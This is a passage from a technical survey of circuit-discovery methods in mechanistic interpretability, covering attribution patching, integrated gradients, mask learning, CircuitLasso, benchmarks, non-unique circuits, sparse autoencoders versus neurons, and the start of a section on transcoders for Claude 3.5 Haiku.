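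Syed and colleagues compared the results of attribution patching and ACDC with circuits that researchers had found by hand. Attribution patching matched those circuits better on two of three tasks, even though it only approximates the patching that ACDC does. In a small model that completes Python documentation, its scores explained only 27% of the variance in the real patching effects and were about twice as large as those effects. Syed and colleagues suggest using attribution patching to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. On the one task where they tried this, it did better than attribution patching alone.

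A linear estimate fails when the output doesn't change linearly. In the two-edge example, the gradient for A is $6(1-a)$, which is zero at the clean value $a = 1$. Attribution patching therefore gives A a score of 0, although removing A has three times the effect of removing B. A search that uses these scores to keep one edge would keep B instead of A.

The same problem rules out KL divergence as a metric for plain attribution patching. On the clean prompt, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero.

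### Integrated gradients and second-order corrections

Integrated gradients avoid flat spots by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Hanna and colleagues blended the token embeddings of the two prompts in different proportions, ran the model on each blend, and scored edges by

$$s_{\mathrm{IG}}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{n}(z - z')\right)$$

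where $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the embeddings of the whole clean and corrupted prompts. They used $n = 5$, which makes the method about five times as expensive as plain attribution patching. In the two-edge example, the gradients for A at the five points are 4.8, 3.6, 2.4, 1.2 and 0. Their average is 2.4, so A now ranks above B.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits found with integrated gradients were always at least as faithful as those found with plain attribution patching. For small circuits, the difference was about 0.1 of the model's performance on greater-than and at least 0.2 on naming the country of a capital city. On subject–verb agreement, every circuit that plain attribution patching found with fewer than 1,000 edges was completely unfaithful. The method had scored the edge from the embedding to the first MLP too low, and many of the heads it selected had no incoming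 edges.

Integrated gradients didn't always match real patching. On the Mary-and-John task, with logit difference as the metric, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of 0.6, while circuits built from real patching scores soon passed 0.8. Overall, the integrated-gradients scores were no closer to the real effects than the earlier gradient method's scores, but they ranked the 50 or so most important edges better.

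Another remedy is to estimate the curvature that the linear score leaves out. For one component with activation $x$ and a patch that changes it by $\delta$,

$$M(x+\delta) - M(x) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate the second term as well, at about three times the cost of a single backward pass. Edge A has a second derivative of −6 and $\delta = -1$, so the correction is −3, which is exactly the real effect because the example has no higher-order terms.

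| Estimated drop in $M$ | Edge A | Edge B |
|---|---|---|
| Real patching | 3 | 1 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps | 2.4 | 1 |
| Second-order correction | 3 | 1 |

Zhang and Wang found that most of the error in real models comes from how later layers respond to the patch. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections that used only the component's own curvature made the estimates worse.

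Correcting every component would take a lot of computation, so they calculate a reliability score for each one, which is the size of the second term divided by the size of the first. A score near 1 means curvature could cancel or double the estimate, so they correct only components with high scores. A version that splits the patch into five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights.

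### Learning which parts to keep

Mask learning treats the search as a training problem. The model's own weights stay fixed, and each node or edge $i$ gets a trainable number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 that blends its corrupted activation with its clean one. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}(m) + c\sum_i m_i$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ measures how far the masked model falls short and $c$ is the price of keeping a part. At the end, the method rounds each $m_i$ to 0 or 1.

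In the two-edge example with $c = 2$ and $L_{\text{task}} = 4 - M$, keeping B lowers the task loss by 1 but adds a penalty of 2, so B's mask falls to 0. For A with mask value $m$, the reduction in task loss minus the penalty is $3(1-(1-m)^2) - 2m$. This is largest at $m = 2/3$, so A's mask rounds to 1. With $c = 0.5$, both edges are kept.

Subnetwork probing, first used to look for linguistic information in models, learns masks over heads and MLPs. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to circuits and found it competitive with ACDC. They also ran each search on networks reset so that they could no longer continue repeated sequences. Subnetwork probing with zero ablation still found subgraphs that matched these networks' output fairly well, so it may be more likely to find circuits that don't exist. Edge Pruning, from 2024, learns masks over edges. Researchers also use learned masks on models trained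 with mostly zero weights.

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, removed the need for corrupted prompts. They replace part of each activation $h_i$ with random noise $\epsilon_i$ that has the same mean and variance:

$$\hat h_i = m_i h_i + (1-m_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

Training keeps the noisy model's predictions close to the original model's while letting as little information through as possible. The circuit excludes parts that can tolerate noise.

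On the Mary-and-John task, IBCircuit preserved more of the logit difference than ACDC or attribution patching as the number of edges fell. On greater-than, it did better than both when selecting edges, but worse than ACDC when selecting a few nodes. Bian and colleagues suspect this is because greater-than has many correct answers. The largest model they tried was GPT-2 XL, which has 12 times as many weights as GPT-2 small but 69 times as many edges (2.2 million).

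### Interactions that single scores miss

Scoring edges separately can fail even when every score is exact. If edges A and B are redundant, so that either alone gives the full logit difference of 4, patching just one of them leaves the difference at 4. Both edges therefore score zero, and a search that selects edges by score discards both.

ACDC does better here because its deletions accumulate. It deletes the edge it tests first, then keeps the other because the first is already gone. But which edge it keeps depends on the order of testing, and neither {A} nor {B} is complete. Integrated gradients can also help, because blending whole prompts weakens both edges together. If $M = 4(1-(1-a)(1-b))$, five steps give each edge a score of 1.6.

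The backup heads in the Mary-and-John circuit are a harder case because they contribute much more when the name movers fail. *Slaying the Hydra* measured an effect of 0.14 from patching the name movers and 0.74 from patching their backups, although the name movers matter more in normal operation. When the test also held components downstream of the patch at their normal values, the backups couldn't compensate, and the effects became 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

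Nobody knows in advance which components to hold fixed, and there are too many combinations to try them all, so JuntaLearner, the search method in the same paper, samples them. It gives every head a trainable score, draws sets of heads that favor high scores, patches each set, and raises the scores of heads in sets whose patching has a large effect. The sets start large, to reveal joint effects, and shrink during training to separate the heads that matter from the rest.

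In all three models tested, shrinking the sets gave better results than training on single heads throughout. Holding downstream heads fixed made all the results worse in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to their task but less faithful. The benefit therefore came mostly from patching heads together.

### Regression on recorded activations

All of these methods intervene on the model or estimate the result of intervening. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose a cheaper approach called CircuitLasso. It runs the model normally, records the activations, and tries to predict each node's activation from those of earlier nodes. If $X$ contains the recorded activations, the method looks for a matrix $A$ that minimises

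$$\lVert X - A^\top X\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A\rVert_1$$

The second term sums the absolute values of the coefficients and drives most of them to exactly zero. The nonzero coefficients are the edges. Only earlier nodes may predict later ones, so the graph has no loops.

Yin and colleagues tested this on a version of the Mary-and-John task and on 16 models from InterpBench, a set of small transformers that other researchers had trained to contain known circuits. An error is an edge that is missing or shouldn't be there.

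| Method | Average errors | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16 s |
| Attribution patching | 3.61 | 34 s |
| Integrated gradients | 2.98 | 49 s |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as integrated gradients and took a third of the time. For all three methods, most of the errors were missing edges. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso made slightly fewer errors (2.84) but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

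The savings matter more for learned features, which can number in the tens of thousands at each layer. Yin and colleagues looked for features that a classifier was using to guess a person's profession from their gender. Their search took 107 seconds in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908 for a method that patches activations. The test covered features at only one layer, so it doesn't show how long finding a full circuit would take.

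The drawback of this faster method is that an edge shows only that one activation helps predict another, not that changing the first would change the second. In GPT-2 small, for example, CircuitLasso connected a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues consider this a spurious correlation, probably caused by words that often occur together in the training data. When they tested their circuits for grammatical judgements by ablation, the circuits were about as faithful as those from the patching method.

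### What the searches cost

| Method | Work required | Largest model tried |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One forward pass per edge | GPT-2 small in the original study |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes, one backward pass | 9 billion weights |
| Integrated gradients | A forward and backward pass at each of about five steps | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Mask learning | A forward and backward pass at each training step | CodeLlama-13B, with Edge Pruning |
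| JuntaLearner | Several patched runs at each training step | Llama-3.1-8B |
| CircuitLasso | One forward pass, then regression | Gemma-2-9B |

This is the work for one batch of prompts, except for CircuitLasso's regression. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) provides 13 search methods in one library. The researchers have since run ACDC on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. By default, their library runs IBCircuit for 1,000 passes through the training data. They recommend integrated gradients as the default method.

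The fastest method depends on the size of the model. On its slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for patching each head separately. In the two smaller models, patching each head separately was two to eight times faster than JuntaLearner.

### Benchmarks

Early studies scored a search by how well it recovered a circuit that people had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues warn that hand-found circuits are an unreliable standard. Their version of the Mary-and-John circuit has 1,041 edges, and the researchers who found it probably included some that don't matter and missed some that do. Overlap also treats all edges as equally important. Hanna and colleagues ran circuits for one task on the prompts of another, and found that moderate overlap predicted very little about how well a circuit would work on the other task. The circuit for naming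 categories ("diamonds, and other gems") and the circuit for naming a capital's country shared 58% of their combined nodes. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit had only 0.20 on the category task.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) measures faithfulness instead. It takes circuits of increasing size from a method's ranking, plots their faithfulness against size, and computes two scores. The first is the area under the curve, where higher is better, and the second is the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better. If a method's circuits all perform exactly like the model, it scores 1 and 0. If the circuits all have 1.5 times the model's logit difference, it scores 1.5 and 0.5, which is better on the first score but worse on the second.

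This difference changes which of two recent methods ranks higher. *Slaying the Hydra* compared JuntaLearner with Matryoshka Attribution, a 2026 method that learns to rank components by patching everything outside the circuit, on 12 combinations of models and tasks from the benchmark. Matryoshka Attribution did better on the area under the curve, mostly because its circuits overshot the model's performance. On the second score, converted so that a perfect method would total 12, JuntaLearner got 9.1 and Matryoshka Attribution 1.0.

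The same paper also ran its own tests on five tasks in three models. It scored circuits on faithfulness, the damage from removing them, and the damage to the target task minus the average damage to other tasks. Each score is an average over circuit sizes, weighted toward small circuits.

| Method | Faithfulness | Damage when removed | Damage minus harm to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
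| Exact patching of single heads | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner is hardly better on average than patching heads one at a time, so interactions seem to matter less for these rankings than the backup heads would suggest. Integrated gradients come last here, although they beat plain attribution patching in Hanna and colleagues' tests. Those tests ranked edges in one small model by absolute score. The tests here rank heads in three models, using signed scores for the two gradient methods and exact patching. Neither result shows which method is better in general.

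### Scores that change with the ablation

The sensitivity to ablation that Miller and colleagues found can even reverse the ranking of two search methods, as Seth and colleagues point out.

The choice of ablation also affects which circuit a search finds. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on the Mary-and-John task several times with the same threshold. With corrupted activations as replacements, the circuits had 353 edges on average and picked the right name 91% of the time. With zeros, they had 2,195 edges and picked it 88% of the time. Corrupted activations still carry everything the two sentences share, such as their grammar, which the circuit has to supply itself when the replacements are zeros.

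Seth and colleagues report six checks for each circuit instead of one score. This makes it easier to notice a circuit that passes only under one kind of ablation, but a researcher still has to decide which check fits the question.

### Many circuits for one task

Even with the ablation fixed, a search may have many good answers. Méloux and colleagues examined formally in 2025 whether a behaviour has only one mechanistic explanation, using simple models and tasks. Chen and colleagues took the question to pretrained language models. They used DiscoGP, a mask-learning method that sets everything outside the circuit to zero, and added a penalty for edges that an earlier search had already selected:

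$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} m_e$$

Here $R$ is the earlier circuit, $E$ is the set of all edges, and $m_e$ is the current mask value of edge $e$.

For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, this produced the two circuits with 4.1% overlap. They have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, and without either circuit the rest of the model does no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges, roughly half as many. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by between 5% and 11%.

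Searches can find different circuits even without the penalty. In 20 searches that differed only in their random starting values, the circuits had an average of 987 edges, and just 20 edges appeared in all of them, compared with 11 when the penalty was used.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core. However, 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, so the 11 shared edges are not an accident. Those edges alone selected the right name more than 90% of the time.

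The smallest circuit found has only three edges and 86.7% accuracy. It runs from the embedding to the first MLP, then to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Because no edge in the circuit reaches the head's queries or keys, the head presumably attends equally to every position. It would then suppress "John" twice and "Mary" once, which is enough to give "Mary" the higher logit. If so, the circuit solves the task by a shortcut. In the full model, the head instead attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers the logit of the right answer.

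When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges, DiscoGP could no longer find a good circuit for the task as a whole. But when run separately on sentences that name "Mary" first and sentences that name "John" first, it found sparse, accurate circuits without them. Removing any one of the edges from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. This difference is hard to explain, since the three edges form a single chain and removing one already breaks it.

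Other search methods gave unstable answers too. ACDC tests the heads in a layer in numerical order, which is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues shuffled that order, the resulting circuits shared 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one of them. Attribution patching selected different edges when only the names in the prompts changed.

The number of circuits that pass depends on how strict the test is. To be accurate on this task, a circuit only has to score "Mary" higher than "John", by any margin. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of Edge Pruning, one trained to choose the right name and one trained to match the model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary.

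| Edge Pruning trained to | Smallest overlap between two circuits | Average edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right name | 6% | 320 | 98.7% |
| Match all the probabilities | 34% | 499 | 97.0% |

Matching the full output made the circuits much more alike. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the search must also keep edges unrelated to the task. Matching the full output is a partial remedy at best, because two circuits with a 34% overlap still differ in most of their edges.

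Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many answers. If each edge adds a small vector to the final result, many different subsets of edges will add up to nearly the same total, and small differences don't matter as long as the right answer leads by some margin. There are more than $10^{1900}$ ways to choose 1,000 of GPT-2 small's edges. The argument assumes that the edges' contributions are roughly additive, and it shows only that alternative circuits exist, not that the model uses them. Chen and colleagues still regard the circuits as meaningful, but as some of many possible explanations for a behaviour.

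### One circuit for several mechanisms

The opposite problem is a single circuit that combines unrelated mechanisms. Search methods average their scores over a dataset, which assumes that the model handles every example in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested a case where this assumption is false. They mixed equal parts of two tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. They used integrated gradients to search for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B and kept the top 5% of edges.

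| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores as well on faithfulness as the separate ones, so the score can't show that it is largely the two put together. Of its edges, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the boxes circuit, and 2% to neither. Such a mixture fits easily within the size limit, because 5% of this model's edges is tens of thousands.

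The same thing can happen within what people consider one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks that changed the grammar, complexity or subject matter but kept the rule, such as Mary-and-John sentences with three people instead of two. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but only 0.27 on the eighth.

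A one-way failure doesn't prove there are two mechanisms, because one variant may need a few more parts than the other. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence. All seven came from the Mary-and-John and box tasks, and their circuits overlapped less than those of other pairs (a median of 45%, compared with about 55%).

Rai and colleagues propose scoring the edges separately for each example, clustering examples that rely on similar edges, and then searching for one circuit per cluster. When they mixed whole tasks, every cluster contained examples from only one task. The method also largely separated the two variants in each of the seven pairs, although the researchers had set the number of clusters in advance. In four of those pairs, different circuits clearly worked on different variants, while random grouping showed such a division in only two. For the other 129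 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

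## Subject–verb agreement: circuits of learned features or of plain neurons

Most of the searches above used attention heads and MLP layers as nodes. An explanation in terms of concepts, such as "the subject is plural", needs smaller nodes. Researchers disagree about whether to use the model's own MLP neurons or to train a second network to find features. Subject–verb agreement is convenient for comparing the two because researchers have traced it in both kinds of unit. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should make "are" more likely than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. According to Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, a circuit must at least register whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the position before the verb, and favour the matching verb form.

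### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Its encoder calculates a strength $f_i$ for every feature, and its decoder adds up the features' directions $v_i$ in proportion:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

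$$L = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The penalty discourages active features, so most strengths are zero on any one input. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at each layer of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million weights. Each autoencoder represented a 512-dimensional vector with 32,768 features.

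The reconstruction $\hat x$ is never exact, and the difference $x - \hat x$ is called the error term. Part of the error comes from the penalty. Suppose $x$ has length $a$ along one feature's direction and is zero otherwise. The loss is then $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature of strength 3 comes out as 2.5, and one weaker than 0.5 disappears. The error term therefore contains weak features and part of the strong ones, along with anything the autoencoder hasn't learned a direction for. In Marks and colleagues' autoencoders, it accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

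### Circuits made of features

Marks and colleagues treated the features and the error terms as nodes of the model. With the error terms included, the graph still computes exactly what the model does, though nobody can interpret those nodes. A node's score estimates how much a metric $m$ would change under activation patching, which replaces the node's value with its value from the other sentence of a pair. For "The teacher" and "The teachers", $m$ is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". Plain attribution patching estimated these effects well except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where its scores were too low. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, with gradients taken at ten blends of each node's two values. They scored edges with a similar approximation and kept the nodes and edges that scored above chosen thresholds.

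They searched for circuits in four kinds of sentence, including ones with a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars") and ones with a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like"). A feature circuit of fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, whereas a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 to account for half. These figures exclude the first two layers, whose nodes mostly respond to particular words and so can't be expected to carry over to new sentences. The feature count also includes error nodes, each of which is a whole vector and can hold far more information than one neuron. Without the residual stream's error nodes, the feature circuits performed much worse. A later version of the work added Gemma-2-2B, and according to Yao and colleagues the circuits in both models had fewer than 250 nodes.

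Marks and colleagues labelled all 86 nodes of a smaller circuit, which handles agreement across a relative clause. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and directly promote verbs that match. Others detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase and help carry the subject's number to the end of it. The circuit for agreement across prepositional phrases shares many of these features. The labels make the algorithm understandable, but the 86 nodes have a faithfulness of 0.21, so they don't account for most of the model's behaviour on this task.

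### Removing features from a biased classifier

Marks and colleagues also used a feature circuit to repair a classifier. They trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier mostly learned to detect gender. Its circuit had 67 features, and they inspected each one by reading the texts that activated it most and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women, and set them to zero.

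They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how well the output predicts gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column is the profession accuracy for whichever of the four groups scored lowest.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
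| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repair needed no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. The researchers could not interpret the individual neurons, so for the neuron version they needed these examples to measure the neurons' effects on balanced data and choose which to remove, and it still did worse. This is one of the better demonstrations that a circuit can be useful, although it covers one bias in a very small model.

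### Circuits made of neurons

In these comparisons, Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of a vector inside the model. For an MLP layer, they used the coordinates of its output rather than the activations of what are usually called MLP neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce and at Stanford, argues that this choice made neurons look worse than they are. The nonlinear function in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning features with single neurons during training. It does not act separately on the output coordinates, each of which sums contributions from 14,336 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. On the same four kinds of sentence, switching from output coordinates to neuron activations made circuits about 100 times smaller.

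With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of features. The Transluce researchers closed this gap with RelP (relevance patching). Like attribution patching, RelP multiplies the change in a node's activation by a gradient, but it takes the gradient from a simplified model. That model makes every nonlinear step linear by freezing its input-dependent factor at its current value. The frozen factors include the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation. Where two signals multiply, RelP halves the gradient to avoid counting their product twice.

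For example, Llama's MLPs use the function $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1. At $x = -1.28$ the function reaches its minimum of −0.28. Its slope there is zero, so an ordinary gradient gives the input a score of zero. RelP freezes $\sigma(x)$ at 0.22 and gives a score of $-1.28 \times 0.22 = -0.28$, which is exactly the difference between this output and the output at $x = 0$. In a deep network the frozen factors would also change, so RelP is only an approximation. The Transluce researchers used it to choose neurons and then ran the ablation tests on the original model.

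A better ranking can make the same network look sparser. Suppose ten neurons carry a behaviour, and a noisy method ranks nine of them at the top and the last one 150th. A circuit built from the top of that list needs 150 neurons to work, while one built from an accurate ranking needs ten. The size of a circuit found this way is therefore only an upper limit on the number of nodes the behaviour requires. This also applies to features, but RelP helped them less than neurons, slightly improving the circuits of MLP features and not improving those of residual stream features.

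With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons, out of some 459,000 in the model, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The circuit counts a neuron once for each token position where it matters. RelP also needed one backward pass instead of ten. The circuit's small size and high scores are good evidence that neurons can match autoencoder features on this task, with no second network to train and no error term. They are weaker evidence that neurons would match the best possible features, because the Llama autoencoders had 32,768 features each, as many as those for Pythia-70M, although Llama has over 100 times as many weights.

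The circuits are also much less sparse in edges than in nodes. A circuit built from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons needs about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

They also traced the two-step question of naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model answer with capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

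### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues used RelP to build a much smaller agreement circuit in Pythia-1B. They added a few neurons by hand and pruned the ones that made no difference, leaving 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and respond strongly to plural nouns. The head carries the subject's grammatical number to the final position, where the other eight neurons adjust the prediction of the verb. Some of those eight work against the correct form, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

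On sentences with a prepositional phrase, the model preferred the right verb by 3.48 nats. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages cut this to 0.76, a drop of 78%. Copying the activations from the sentence with the opposite subject moved the preference 83% of the way to that sentence's value. Results on Wikipedia sentences were similar, at 73% and 82%. Almost all of the head's effect passed through one direction of its 256-dimensional output. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) also found a head in Gemma 2B that writes the subject's number along a single direction, and a neuron that contributes more than any other in its layer to the choice of verb. That neuron promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative.

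Yao and colleagues do not claim that the 18 neurons are the complete mechanism. They left out the first MLP layer, because ablating it disrupts the model generally, and other neurons and a second head also carry the subject's number. The circuit failed when they added an adverb to the sentences. Its size is not directly comparable with that of Transluce's 200-neuron circuit, because the latter had to reproduce nearly all of the behaviour with every other neuron ablated.

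### The dispute over legible neurons

A small circuit is easy to understand only if its neurons are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that nearly all neurons are easy to understand. Cammarata co-authored "Zoom In", which described the neuron that responds to both cat faces and cars, and he now argues that he and his colleagues misread such examples as superposition. He attributes the confusing late layers of InceptionV1 to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. After retraining the network with ordinary architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

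From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks most apparent mixtures come from a neuron's original job broadening during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns that the 90% depends on how weak an activation is counted and on what is regarded as a single job. The second choice matters a great deal because almost any two concepts can seem related in hindsight.

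*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), on the news site Newsroom America, summarises MIT Technology Review's interview with Cammarata and the reactions it reported from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives outsiders an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because one can know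 what a neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them produce an answer.

Three weeks after these objections, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those MLPs to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used them to tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That comparison is fairly easy, because most random text has nothing to do with a given neuron. Predicting activations token by token is harder, and for strong activations the predictions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from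 ablating the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The sparsity result looks different across models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the number rose:

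| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's test also left untouched one MLP that processes every token. If that MLP is counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. These figures measure how many neurons matter, not whether each has a single function. inneratom-ai has announced a separate study to test the 90% estimate.

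*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. A neuron can still serve unrelated inputs on different occasions. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its effect on the output is easy to describe, even though the two subjects have nothing else in common. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

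Even if individual neurons are interpretable, other parts of the network could still use superposition. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, researchers could use neurons as the nodes of a circuit but would still have to disentangle the signals that pass between them through the residual stream.

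## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers traced circuits in a commercial model using learned features rather than neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method and demonstrated it mostly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces an attribution graph, which shows how the active features influenced one another and the next token on a single prompt. The graph is narrower in scope than the Mary-and-John circuit, which is meant to work for every sentence of its type.

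### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder finds features in a vector, but it doesn't describe how an MLP layer turns one set of features into another. Each feature is usually a combination of many neurons, and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, so the effect of one feature on the next depends on what else is active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) pointed out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that circuits traced through these neurons either become too large to handle or fail to separate what holds for one input from what holds in general.

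"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" uses transcoders to analyze Claude 3.5 Haiku. A transcoder is a wide network that receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output, with only a few of its features active at a time. The transcoder replaces the layer, so the analysis doesn't include the layer's neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer, but they can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the stream that layer $\ell$ reads, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the imitated MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

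$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises

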